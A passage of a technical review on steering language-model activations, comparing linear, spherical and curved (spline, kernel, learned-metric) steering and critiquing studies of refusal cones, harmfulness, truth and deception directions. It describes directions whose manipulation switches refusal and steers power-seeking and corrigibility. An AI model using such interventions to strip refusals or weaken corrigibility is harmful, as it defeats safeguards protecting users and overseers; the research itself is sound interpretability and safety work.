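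The steering results were less favourable to strict preservation of length. Aparin and Gaintseva measured perplexity on 200 ordinary Wikipedia passages, as a multiple of the unsteered model's perplexity, and accuracy on 300 MMLU questions. At high γ, spherical steering raised perplexity much more than matched addition did and lost more MMLU accuracy. To isolate the length, they then fixed the direction and varied only the scale β:

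| Target cosine γ | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | Task gain at β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.6 points |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 6.0 points |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | 6.7 points |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | 3.5 points |

The first four columns of numbers give the perplexity ratio, and the last gives the improvement in the steered behaviour, such as the share of positive continuations. Changing β altered this improvement by at most 2.5 points at any γ. At γ = 0.7, making the activations 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of 1.8.

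This supports the claim that keeping the length fixed can harm fluency, but the practical benefit is smaller than the factor suggests. A perplexity 84 times normal still indicates severe damage, and steering this hard also gave a smaller task gain than γ = 0.3 or 0.5. At γ = 0.3, steering achieved most of its gain with a modest rise in perplexity, and β hardly mattered. Judging by this table, lowering γ works better than raising β. The 70-billion-parameter model shows the same order with larger penalties, from 453 down to 282 at γ = 0.7.

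Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that length acts as capacity, so forcing a strong concept into a fixed length leaves less room for everything else. The scale β fits this explanation poorly because it enlarges the concept and everything else in the same proportion, and the next normalisation removes the difference between the scaled and unscaled activations. The effect more likely arises because later blocks add their outputs to the residual stream, as described above. If steering causes these blocks to produce unsuitable outputs, those outputs make up a smaller share of a longer activation. The study doesn't test either explanation.

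Renormalised addition differs from ordinary addition only in the length of the resulting activation, and the two behaved almost identically at all strengths. One possible reason is that a fixed vector barely turns very long activations, such as the first token's in Llama and Qwen models, while the matched methods turn every token to the same cosine. Fixed-angle rotation also preserves length but raised perplexity much more than renormalised addition at high strengths. So how the turning is distributed over tokens matters at least as much as whether length is preserved.

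A final experiment kept the length and the cosine fixed and rotated only the perpendicular part of the activation. Rotating it by 0.2 radians (about 11°) raised perplexity by a further 22 to 23%. This is a reason to keep that part's direction unchanged, as both spherical steering and addition do.

### What predicts an unreliable steering vector

Choosing a better rotation angle or vector length doesn't help if the steering vector is wrong for many inputs. Braun looked for signs of this problem in the training data. Each of his 36 datasets contains questions with two possible answers, one of which matches a behaviour such as preferring a small immediate reward. He gave Llama 2-7B-Chat each of 250 questions twice, once with the matching answer filled in and once with the other. He averaged the 250 differences between the paired activations at layer 13 to get the steering vector, then added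 it at strength 1 on 500 new questions and measured the change in the log-odds of the matching answer. He considered a dataset unreliable to the extent that steering lowered these log-odds on individual questions.

Steering tended to be more reliable when the individual differences had a higher average cosine similarity to the steering vector, and when the distance between the class means along that vector was larger relative to the spread within the classes. Braun attributes the failures to nonlinear representations.

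Curvature would certainly reduce agreement. If each training pair on the weekday circle consisted of a day and the following day, the seven differences would have the same length but point in seven different directions. Their average would be zero, even without noise.

But scatter around a straight line also lowers agreement. If every difference were the same vector of length 1 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 in each of the model's 4,096 dimensions, the noise would have a typical length of 1.9 and the average agreement would be only about 0.46. Separation would be low too if the noise along the vector were large. The answer format could also produce scatter. Many of the paired prompts differ only in whether the final letter is A or B. If the matching answer is A in half of them, the difference between the letters has one sign in half the pairs and the opposite sign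 in the rest, so it cancels in the average but still lowers agreement.

However, random scatter doesn't by itself explain why steering fails. In the example with noise, averaging 250 pairs gives a vector whose cosine with the true one is 0.99, despite the low agreement. Something else must help explain the correlation, and curvature is only one candidate. The model may represent the behaviour weakly, in which case the true vector is short compared with the scatter and adding it has little effect. Or the dataset may combine several behaviours with different directions, so that the average fits none of them well.

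Two other findings suggest that the unreliability of steering depends on the dataset. Braun built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. For the same behaviour, the vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one type tended to be easy with the others. Earlier work by Tan and colleagues, on which the thesis builds, found that the same datasets tended to be hard to steer in both Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat, and that part of the unreliability came from the models' preference for particular answer tokens. The similarity between models doesn't exclude curvature, because both could share a curved representation, but a preference for an answer token such as "A" is unrelated to curvature.

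If the behaviour is encoded on a curve, the direction of the individual differences should change systematically with the starting value, and most of their variation should lie in a few dimensions. Random noise would spread over many dimensions, and a mixture of behaviours would form separate groups. Average agreement can't distinguish these patterns. A direct test would order the examples by the degree of the behaviour and check whether a vector that depends on the starting point steers more reliably than a constant one. Questions with only two answers don't provide such an order, so the correlations can help identify when a vector may fail but are weak evidence that curvature is the reason.

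## Steering along a fitted curve or surface

On a curve, the right steering vector depends on where the activation already is. To find it, an experimenter needs an encoder e, which gives an activation's intrinsic coordinate, and a decoder s, which gives the point on the curve for a coordinate. Steering then takes four steps:

1. Map the activation to its coordinate, u = e(h).
2. Compute the remainder r = h − s(u), which holds everything the curve doesn't describe.
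3. Change u to the desired value u′.
4. Map back and restore the remainder, h′ = s(u′) + r.

Altogether, this adds s(u′) − s(u) to the activation. If the curve is a straight line, s(u) = c + uv, then the added vector is (u′ − u)v wherever the activation started, so the procedure is ordinary additive steering.

Adding the remainder back unchanged works only if it means the same thing everywhere on the curve. It doesn't on the weekday ring, where the angle gives the day and the distance from the centre gives the intensity. If the ring has radius 1, an activation at (1.3, 0) has the remainder (0.3, 0). Moving the coordinate a quarter turn and adding this remainder back gives (0.3, 1), at an angle of 73° and a distance of 1.04. Rotating the activation instead gives (0, 1.3), which has the right angle and keeps the full intensity. So if the encoding of other variables depends on the position along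 the curve, the fit has to include them too, which turns the curve into a surface.

### Splines through class means

The version with the most evidence comes from Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, who call it manifold steering. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They then fitted a curve for each task:

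1. Record the activation at layer 28 for every question, and keep its first 64 principal components.
2. Average the activations of all questions with the same correct answer, which gives one mean per day, month, letter or age.
3. Draw a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through the means in their known order. The curve is closed for weekdays and months and open for letters and ages.

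Steering along the spline from Tuesday to Friday uses 50 points on the curve between the two days' means. Each point in turn replaces the activation's position in the 64 dimensions. Linear steering instead uses 50 points on the straight line between the same two means.

They also fitted a curve to the model's behaviour. For each answer, they averaged the model's probabilities for the possible answers, with one further entry for all other tokens. They took the square root of each probability and drew a spline through the results. The straight-line distance between two of these square-rooted distributions, divided by √2, is the Hellinger distance between the original distributions. This is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and it runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap.

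The outputs have a circular order only because the model gives some probability to neighbouring days. If it always gave 90% to the correct day and 5% to each neighbour, the Hellinger distance would be 0.76 between adjacent days, 0.97 between days two apart and 1 between days three apart. If it gave 100% to the correct day, all seven distributions would be equally far apart.

Wurgaft and colleagues compared the two curves in three ways, with these results:

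| Task | Distance correlation: curve | Distance correlation: line | Energy: curve | Energy: line | Reverse fit: optimised path | Reverse fit: line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The distance correlations compare how far apart two values are in activation space with how far apart they are along the behaviour curve. Distances measured along the activation curve match the behaviour distances much better than straight-line distances do. The paper concludes that the two curves have nearly the same geometry, up to scale.

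This 0.999 agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Distance along each curve is the sum of the steps between consecutive points, in an order the researchers chose. If all steps are about the same length, the tenth and fifteenth values are about five steps apart on both curves. Random points in a high-dimensional space are also nearly equidistant, so two open curves through unrelated sets of points could also agree almost perfectly. Shuffling the alphabet before fitting both curves would show how much of the 0.999 depends on the model.

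The energy is the Bhattacharyya distance, −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), between the steered output and the nearest point on the behaviour curve, integrated over the steering path. An energy of zero would mean that every output looked like one the model produces without intervention. Steering along the curve gave energies 2.6 to 3.0 times lower than steering along the line, with an average of 2.8.

Steering along the curve from Monday to Friday changes the model's most likely answer to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday, while steering along the straight line makes probability jump between days that aren't adjacent. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a shorter account of the weekday experiment, reports that the model sometimes predicts tokens on the straight path that aren't days of the week.

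However, both paths start and end at the same two means, so they give the same output at each end, and the curve is better only in between. Someone who only wants the model to answer "Friday" can move the activation directly to the Friday mean and skip the intermediate states. The comparison also leaves out the worst failure of a fixed vector, which is that it moves some starting days in the wrong direction, because linear steering is given both the start and the target here.

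Even for intermediate values, it is unclear how much the curvature contributes. The spline from Tuesday to Friday passes through the means for Wednesday and Thursday, so we would expect the model to answer Wednesday and Thursday at those points. Straight segments from each day to the next would pass through the same means. They would also stay close to the curve, since on an evenly spaced ring of seven days the midpoint of each segment is at 90% of the ring's radius. Comparing the spline with these segments would show how much of the benefit comes from the smooth curve and how much from passing through the intermediate days' means.

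### Working backwards from the output

The reverse test leaves less room for other explanations. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the behaviour curve and had an optimiser search for activations that would produce those outputs, without using any information about the spline through the activations. They then measured how closely the resulting path followed that spline, as an R² in which 1 is a perfect match. The optimised path matched the spline better than a straight line did in all four tasks, though for ages the R² was only 0.47. The search was confined to the 32 dimensions in which the task's activations vary most, which makes a match more likely and leaves open whether activations elsewhere could produce the same outputs.

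The paper describes the three kinds of path as geodesics under different rules for the cost of a small step:

- Under the flat rule, a step costs its ordinary length, and the cheapest path is a straight line.
- Under the density rule, a step of length ℓ costs ℓ/√(αρ + β), where ρ measures how common activations are at that point and α and β are constants. Steps through empty regions are expensive, so the cheapest path stays near natural activations.
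- Under the pullback rule, a step costs as much as it changes the output distribution, plus a small amount proportional to its ordinary length.

Suppose ρ = 1 on a circle of radius 1 and 0 elsewhere, with α = 1 and β = 0.01. The straight line between opposite points has length 2, but the density rule multiplies length by 10 off the circle, so the line's weighted length is 20. The path halfway around the circle has length 3.14 but a weighted length of only about 3.13, so the rule ranks it ahead of the straight line. In the experiments, the researchers followed the spline directly instead of searching for the path with the smallest weighted length.

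### Surfaces and a simulated car

When a variable has two intrinsic coordinates, the curve becomes a surface. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and showed the model long sequences produced by random walks between adjacent squares. After enough context, the activations reflect the layout of the grid. Co-occurrences of these words in the training data can't explain this, because the grid exists only in the prompt. A smooth surface through the 25 mean activations gave a distance correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.90 for straight lines. Moving along one of the surface's coordinates changed the vertical position in the model's predictions and left the horizontal position nearly unchanged, and moving along the other did the reverse. Linear steering again jumped between the endpoints.

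They also tested a small video model that predicts the next frame of Mountain Car, a simulation of a car in a valley. The distance correlation was 0.99 for steering along the curve and 0.06 for steering in a straight line. But they calculated the "output" distribution over positions from the distance between the activation and the mean activation for each position, so both curves came from the same activations and the agreement was largely a result of the method. The generated frames are better evidence. Halfway along the straight path, they showed a blurred or ambiguously placed car, while steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill.

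None of these experiments involves a safety-relevant behaviour. The paper leaves refusal, sycophancy and persuasion to future work, including the question of whether the geometry of such concepts can be inferred from behaviour. Unlike the day in the weekday task, a degree of sycophancy is not expressed by a single next token. Fitting the spline also requires knowing the order of the values in advance.

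### Changing a belief without changing its uncertainty

Steering can reach the intended value and still change something else, as Sarfati and colleagues found when they studied how Llama 3.2 1B infers the mean of a list of random numbers. After about 100 numbers from a normal distribution, the model's probabilities for the next number closely match that distribution, so the model has inferred the standard deviation as well as the mean. The researchers traced the curve for the mean with the standard deviation fixed at 100. The activations form a second curve when the mean is fixed at 500 and the standard deviation varies from 20 to 200.

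Suppose a model has been given numbers with a mean of 300 and a spread of 100, and we want it to behave as if the mean were 500 and the spread were the same. Sarfati and colleagues first added half of the difference between the average activations for means of 700 and 300. This moved the mean of the predictions to 500 but made their distribution much wider. When they instead followed a spline through the average activations for intermediate means, the spread stayed much closer to 100. Steering a real model's estimate in a straight line could therefore also increase the model's uncertainty about it.

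This side effect isn't an inevitable result of moving in a straight line. The log-probability of a number x under a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is

μx/σ² − x²/(2σ²) + a constant,

which changes linearly with μ apart from the constant. Averaging the log-probabilities for means of 300 and 700 gives exactly the distribution we want, with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. Averaging the probabilities themselves gives two humps with an overall standard deviation of 224. So a model could encode the mean along a line on which steering preserves the spread, and the widening tells us that Llama does something else.

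Steering along the straight path misses its target, but the wide distributions it produces may resemble the model's ordinary uncertainty after an abrupt change in the prompt. When the numbers in the prompt switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predictions without steering quickly adopted the new mean but became much wider, and took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

Adding the two curves also doesn't predict the activation for every combination of mean and standard deviation. The vector that raises the mean from 300 to 500 at one value of the standard deviation is therefore not quite right at another, and full control would require a fitted surface.

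Sarfati and colleagues also tried to steer with their linear field probe, which has one weight vector for each mean. Adding the difference between the weight vectors for 700 and 300 took the output far from the intended distribution. A smooth path through the weight vectors kept the spread steady, but only while the mean rose from 300 to about 500. Unlike a spline through average activations, this path depends on the geometry of the weight vectors, which varied with the optimiser in the independent reproduction on LessWrong.

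### Curveball steering

The datasets used for most safety-relevant behaviours have only two classes and no known order of values between them. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the general scheme to such data by deriving the curved coordinates from the activations themselves.

Their tool is polynomial kernel principal component analysis, which applies the ordinary method to a longer list that contains products of the activation's entries as well as the entries themselves. For activations with two entries and products of two, the list is

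x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂², x₁x₂,

up to constant factors. With 2,048 entries it would have about two million items, but the method never writes them out. It needs only the inner products between lists, and the formula (x·y + γ)ᵖ gives these directly from the original activations, with p = 2 or 3 as the highest number of entries multiplied together.

1. Fit the kernel components to activations from both classes and keep the first 20.
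2. Compute the two class means in these 20 coordinates and scale their difference to length one. This is the steering direction.
3. For each generated token, compute the 20 coordinates of the current activation. Map them back to activation space and subtract the result from the activation to get the remainder.
4. Move the coordinates by α along the steering direction, map them back and add the remainder.

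A straight step in the 20 coordinates becomes a curved path in activation space, so activations in different regions move in different directions and by different amounts. The map back to activation space is approximate because most points in the 20 coordinates don't correspond exactly to any activation.

Raval and colleagues tested two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. For four behaviours, they measured the change, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the matching answer to a two-option question. For four style traits, they measured the change in the score, from 0 to 100, that another language model gave to written answers. The linear baseline adds the normalised difference of class means.

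| Behaviour or trait | Llama: Curveball | Llama: linear | Phi: Curveball | Phi: linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |

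Curveball had the larger effect in ten of the sixteen comparisons and linear steering in five, with one tie. In Llama, each method had the larger effect in four comparisons, and linear steering had a much larger effect than Curveball for humour and rudeness. The abstract's claim that Curveball consistently outperforms linear steering is therefore too strong.

The most impressive number, a gain of 93.4 points for corrigibility in Phi, comes from a comparison with a very weak baseline. Linear steering moved none of the four behaviours in Phi by more than 2.9 points, although it changed the same model's style by 61 to 90 points. A poor choice of layer, range of strengths or answer format could explain this just as well as curvature. The style scores for Phi also look coarse, since a gain of 100 points is possible only if every answer scored 0 before steering and 100 afterwards. The table shows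 only how strongly each method changed the behaviour, not whether the methods did equal damage to the rest of the text.

The paper offers a possible way to predict whether Curveball or linear steering will work better. For each activation in Llama, it compares how far Curveball moved the activation with how far the activation was from its counterpart in the other class. The rank correlation between these distances was 0.38 to 0.54 for the three behaviours with large gains from Curveball, close to zero for most of the style traits, and −0.42 for corrigibility, where linear steering was slightly better. This pattern is plausible because adapting the step size should help only if the steps are larger where the target is further away. It is still a hypothesis to test on other models, since it rests on eight cases in one model.

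Raval and colleagues also tested Curveball on artificial data from spheres, where its advantage grew with curvature. However, they increased the curvature by shrinking the radius from 100 to 0.5 while using the same range of steering strengths, so a given strength overshoots a small sphere much more than a large one. In this test, Curveball also mapped back to activation space by taking a weighted average of training points. Apart from the restored remainder, its result therefore stays in the region between those points at any strength. These two choices would favour Curveball on small spheres even if following the curve brought no other benefit.

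### What the distortion ratio measures

Raval and colleagues report a distortion ratio for four of the behaviours to show that real activations are curved. They train several variational autoencoders, networks that compress each activation to a short latent code z and then reconstruct it with a decoder. For two activations with codes z₁ and z₂, they search for the shortest path between the codes, where a path's length is the distance the decoder's output moves along it. The distortion ratio is the length of the shortest path divided by ‖z₁ − z₂‖. They take values well above 1 as evidence against a linear geometry.

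But the ratio divides a length in activation space by a length in the latent space, and these have no common unit. For example, the decoder f(z) = 5z, which moves five units along a fixed direction for every unit of z, is perfectly flat. Every path is a straight line, yet every ratio is 5. Such scaling is likely, because the training objective pulls the latent codes towards a variance of 1 whatever the variance of the activations. If a decoder stretches one latent dimension by a factor of 5 and leaves another unchanged, its output is still flat, but the ratio varies between 1 and 5 depending on the pair of points.

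The ratio can also miss curvature. The decoder f(z) = (cos z, sin z) bends a line into a circle without stretching it. For two points half a circle apart, the path length and the distance between the codes are both π, so the ratio is 1. Dividing the path length by the straight-line distance between the two decoded activations would fix both problems. The flat map would then give 1, and opposite points on the circle would give π/2.

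The path length also grows where the autoencoders disagree or are uncertain, so sparse data alone can raise the ratio. The reported ratio rose with curvature on the artificial spheres, which suggests that it can respond to curvature. For real activations, however, we can't tell from a ratio above 1, or from a difference in ratio between two behaviours, how much is due to curvature and how much to scale. The reported ratios are therefore not good evidence that power-seeking or corrigibility lies on a curve, or that curvature explains Curveball's gains.

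### Learning the path from the model's outputs

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) try to reproduce the paths of manifold steering without its labels. Fitting a spline requires knowing which prompts belong to which value, the order of the values, and whether the curve closes. Their method requires only a list of the tokens that name the values, such as the seven weekdays.

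They train an encoder φ, a small neural network, on pairs of prompts with activations h₁ and h₂, so that the straight-line distance between φ(h₁) and φ(h₂) matches the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs for the two prompts. These output distances are the only training signal for which activations are similar. They score each small step in activation space by how far it moves the encoder's output, plus a small amount for the step's ordinary length. To steer between two class means, they start with the straight line between them and adjust the points along it until the total score stops falling. They use the class means only to set the endpoints for the evaluation.

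The encoder is a substitute for the pullback rule above and takes less compute, since the pullback rule requires differentiating through the last layers of the language model. For the days of the week, Oozeer and colleagues also computed the pullback paths directly, and these differed from the encoder's paths by only 0.2% of the distance between their endpoints. This supports the substitution, but both searches began from the same straight line, so their paths would also agree if neither search moved far from it.

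They repeated the four tasks of Wurgaft and colleagues on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Measure | Method | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (lower is better) | Line | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| | Labelled spline | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| | Learned path | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |
| Probability of the target at the end | Line | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
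| | Labelled spline | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| | Learned path | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| Intermediate values visited | Labelled spline | 37% | 82% | 59% | 95% |
| | Learned path | 63% | 50% | 28% | 14% |

The learned path had by far the lowest energy for weekdays and months but the highest for letters and ages. It also skipped most of the intermediate ages, even though passing through intermediate values is a main reason to follow a curve. Oozeer and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of possible answers, which ranges from 7 for weekdays to 91 for ages, but say undertrained encoders could also be responsible.

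The comparison changes both the shape of the path and how much of the activation is replaced. The line and the spline replace only the activation's position in 64 dimensions and keep the rest of the original prompt's activation, while the learned path replaces all 4,096 entries. Every path ends at the same class mean, so the learned path's higher target probability at the end must come from replacing more of the activation. The same difference may explain much of the energy result. When the researchers trained encoders in the 64 dimensions instead, none of the 22 versions they ran steered the model at all. They did not test a straight line in all 4,096 dimensions, but they list it as future work.

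In the table, the labelled spline did no better than the straight line, whereas in the original experiments it reduced the energy by a factor of 2.7 for weekdays and 3.0 for months. This probably isn't a fair test of the original claim. The most likely token was a weekday at only 4 to 5% of the points on either path, and the shape of a path matters little if the model rarely names a day along it. The energies for the same tasks are also about 3 to 270 times smaller than the original ones, so the two setups must differ in other ways. Still, the main result for spline steering doesn't yet have a clean independent replication.

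### Costs, and when a curved path is worth them

Computation is usually the smaller burden. Adding a vector to an activation with 4,096 entries takes 4,096 additions. Projecting the activation to 64 dimensions and back takes about half a million multiplications, which is negligible next to the billions an 8-billion-parameter model performs per token. Curveball compares each new activation with every stored training activation. With 2,000 stored activations of 2,048 entries, each mapping takes about four million multiplications. The method needs three mappings per token, which adds roughly 1% to the computation of a billion-parameter model. The learned paths take longer, about 30 seconds on a GPU for each pair of endpoints, or 3 minutes with the exact pullback rule, but an experimenter can compute them in advance.

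Collecting the data is harder. A spline needs enough examples of every value to estimate a mean, and someone has to know the order of the values. Curveball avoids this but needs thousands of contrasting examples, which another language model generated.

Following a curve can help more when the activation has to move farther. On a circle, the midpoint of a straight line between two points 30 degrees apart is 97% of the radius from the center. This falls to 71% for points 90 degrees apart and 22% for points 154 degrees apart, the angle between Tuesday and Friday. For small changes, a straight step from the right starting point is almost as good as following the curve. Between two measured values, adding the difference between their mean activations reaches the target without a curve.

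A fitted curve is most useful when the target lies between measured values, or when the model has to pass through a range of values and produce sensible output at each one. Setting a model's confidence to a chosen level could be such a case, if confidence turns out to lie on a curve. A fitted curve is usually less useful for switching a behaviour on or off, because only the endpoint matters and two class means don't determine a curve.

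When the shape of the variable is unknown, one can also learn a context-dependent intervention without fitting a manifold. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) trains small changes to the model's attention matrices on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The same trained change moves activations differently in different contexts, and its average effect agrees closely with an ordinary steering vector for some concepts but not for others. Unlike a fitted curve, the trained change has no intrinsic coordinate that a user could read or set.

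## Refusal, harmfulness and deception: one direction or more

Most of the curves described so far belong to variables with many ordered values, such as days, numbers and character counts. Data on refusal, harmfulness and deception usually has only two labels, which is too few to reveal a curve. Researchers have therefore debated how many directions a model uses for each variable. They often find more than one, but several directions may span a flat subspace or form a cone.

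### Refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues proposed that a single direction in activation space determines whether a model accepts or refuses a request. The usual estimate of this direction is the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests. If intervening along this direction changes whether the model refuses, the direction is enough to control refusal, but other directions might be too.

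Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for others in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They used an optimiser to find N perpendicular vectors of length one, b₁ to b_N, such that every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

controls refusal, as long as no weight λ is negative and at least one is positive. Part of the test is that adding more of the combination makes refusal steadily more likely. These combinations form a refusal cone, and the researchers report cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested.

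A two-dimensional cone of this kind is a quarter of a plane, and every direction from b₁ to b₂ produces refusal. The cone is flat because it lies in the subspace spanned by b₁, …, b_N.

The count of five dimensions depends on how weak an effect one still accepts. When Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone, the weakest ones became less effective as the cones gained dimensions. In the Qwen family, this happened faster in smaller models.

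A cone also doesn't show that later layers respond to more than one refusal direction. Suppose they produce a refusal whenever a single weighted sum w·h of the activation h is high. Adding αr to the activation raises this sum by α(w·r), so every direction r with a positive inner product with w makes refusal more likely. If w is (b₁ + … + b₅)/√5, where the b's are perpendicular unit vectors, each b has a cosine of 0.45 with w. All five then pass the addition test, as does every mixture of them with non-negative weights. Wollschläger and colleagues also require a second causal test, which this argument doesn't cover, so their evidence is stronger than the addition test alone.

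They then asked whether the directions act independently. Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers compute with the whole activation. In their experiments, intervening on one direction changed how strongly the activations in later layers expressed a perpendicular direction. So they searched for pairs in which intervening on one direction doesn't change the cosine between the activation and the other direction at any layer. They found several such directions, and intervening on more of them at once had a larger effect in Gemma 2 2B.

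Wollschläger and colleagues take this as evidence of several distinct mechanisms. They may be right, but a single readout that sums several inputs would also respond more strongly when more of them change. It would be stronger evidence if the directions responded to different things, for example one to requests about violence and another to requests about fraud. The researchers did find that trying several directions from a cone and keeping the best one for each prompt helped, which suggests that the directions aren't interchangeable. They also note that they optimised all the directions towards the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

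*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) reports that a nonlinear map captured refusal, while a linear map trained the same way did not. But a contrast between two classes, with no ordered intermediate states, doesn't show that refusal is encoded along a curve.

### Harmfulness

Models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the difference between the mean activations of the two groups could represent the harmfulness of the request, the decision to refuse, or both. Harmless requests that a model refuses would help separate the two.

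Studies of harmfulness avoid part of this problem by using labels for the content instead of for the model's response. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, computed the Fisher discriminant between safe and unsafe prompts at each layer. They picked the layer where it separated the classes best on validation data, then trained a linear probe there. They tested generative models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and several text encoders, which turn text into vectors but don't generate text.

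The results support the claim that one direction is enough within a domain. F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, exceeded 0.90 for finance, regulation and law. They were in the mid-0.70s for social media, and even the strongest generative models reached only the low to mid-0.70s for toxicity.

However, Ermellino and colleagues fitted a separate direction for each domain and each language, because they think safety depends on context. We can't infer from high scores within each domain whether the direction for finance points the same way as the one for computer code. If the directions differ but each works in its own domain, the natural description is a flat subspace containing several directions. Training on one domain and testing on another would show how much the directions overlap.

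They take the toxicity result as a sign that a single linear direction represents toxicity poorly. Curvature could be the reason, but so could small models or ambiguous labels. Their toxicity data consists of implicit hate speech, written to avoid obvious cues, and a small model may not detect it.

Harmfulness may also overlap with other evaluative concepts. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that their 32 antonym axes were concentrated in a small flat subspace, and they suggest that features such as true–false, good–bad and safe–dangerous might share a few dimensions. This would make them easier to monitor together but harder to change separately. Steering along one axis had much smaller side effects on the others in their 70-billion-parameter model than in their 3-billion-parameter model, but the intended effects were also weaker, so the larger model may just be harder to steer.

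### Truth and the problem of negation

In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark argued that language models represent the truth of factual statements linearly. A linear probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic also worked on other topics. A probe trained only on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", failed on negated ones.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activation as

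h = μ + τt_G + τp·t_P,

where μ is the mean activation for the topic. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for every statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does the same for affirmative statements, but for negated ones it points the opposite way.

Suppose that the two directions are perpendicular and have length one. The mean difference between true and false affirmative statements is 2(t_G + t_P), so a probe fitted only on those statements in effect adds the two coordinates:

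| Statement | Along t_G | Along t_P | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Uno" means "one" (true) | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| "Dos" means "enemy" (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| "Dos" does not mean "enemy" (true) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| "Uno" does not mean "one" (false) | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The probe separates the affirmative statements perfectly but gives both negated statements the same score. If t_P had length two, the probe would rank the negated statements in reverse, scoring the true one −3 and the false one +3.

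The subspace is flat in either case, and a linear probe can still solve the problem. When the training data has equal numbers of all four kinds of statement (true and false, affirmative and negated), t_P cancels and the difference between the true and false means is 2t_G. In Llama 3 8B, t_G separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUC of 0.98. The probe trained only on affirmative statements was misleading because t_G and t_P can't be separated using those statements alone.

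The four combinations in the table are the corners of a square, so they also lie on a circle, at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°, but nothing suggests that the arcs between them mean anything. A state at 90°, halfway between a true affirmative statement and a false negated one, has no obvious interpretation, because a sentence can't be partly negated in the way that a date can fall between two others.

Bürger and colleagues estimated how many dimensions represent truth by averaging the activations of true and false statements separately for each topic, then applying principal component analysis to the averages. With affirmative statements alone, one component explained about 60% of the variance. With negated statements included, two components explained over 60%, and they closely matched t_G and t_P. Adding German translations and statements containing "and" or "or" produced no clear third component.

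Two dimensions is a lower bound. After the researchers removed the plane, a linear probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, though it failed on other topics. They attribute this to features that correlate with truth within one topic. They also say other kinds of statement might reveal further linear or nonlinear structure. Their averages include only two levels of truth, so they could hardly have revealed a curve in the degree of truth.

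### Counting deception directions

Removing one direction at a time gives larger counts. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked models to argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and trained a linear probe to tell the arguments apart. They projected the probe's direction out of the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds for Qwen 3B and nearly 100 for Qwen 14B and a 7B DeepSeek model.

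This doesn't mean that Qwen 14B has nearly 100 separate representations of deception, because the procedure can find a second direction even when the classes differ in only one way. In the toy model from the beginning, the means differ by (4, 3) and the two entries have variances of 4 and 1. The best probe uses the direction (1, 3) and classifies 96% of activations correctly if both classes are Gaussian. Projecting out that direction leaves a mean difference of (2.7, −0.9), along which a new probe still gets 77% right. Projecting out the mean difference (4, 3) instead would have left nothing for a linear probe to find.

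With thousands of dimensions, the same effect can continue for many rounds. Limited data adds to this effect because each probe only approximates the best direction and leaves some of the signal behind. The arguments may also differ in several ways, such as style, confidence and how well the facts fit together, and each difference can support its own probe. Boxo and colleagues warn that asking for incorrect arguments may not capture true deception.

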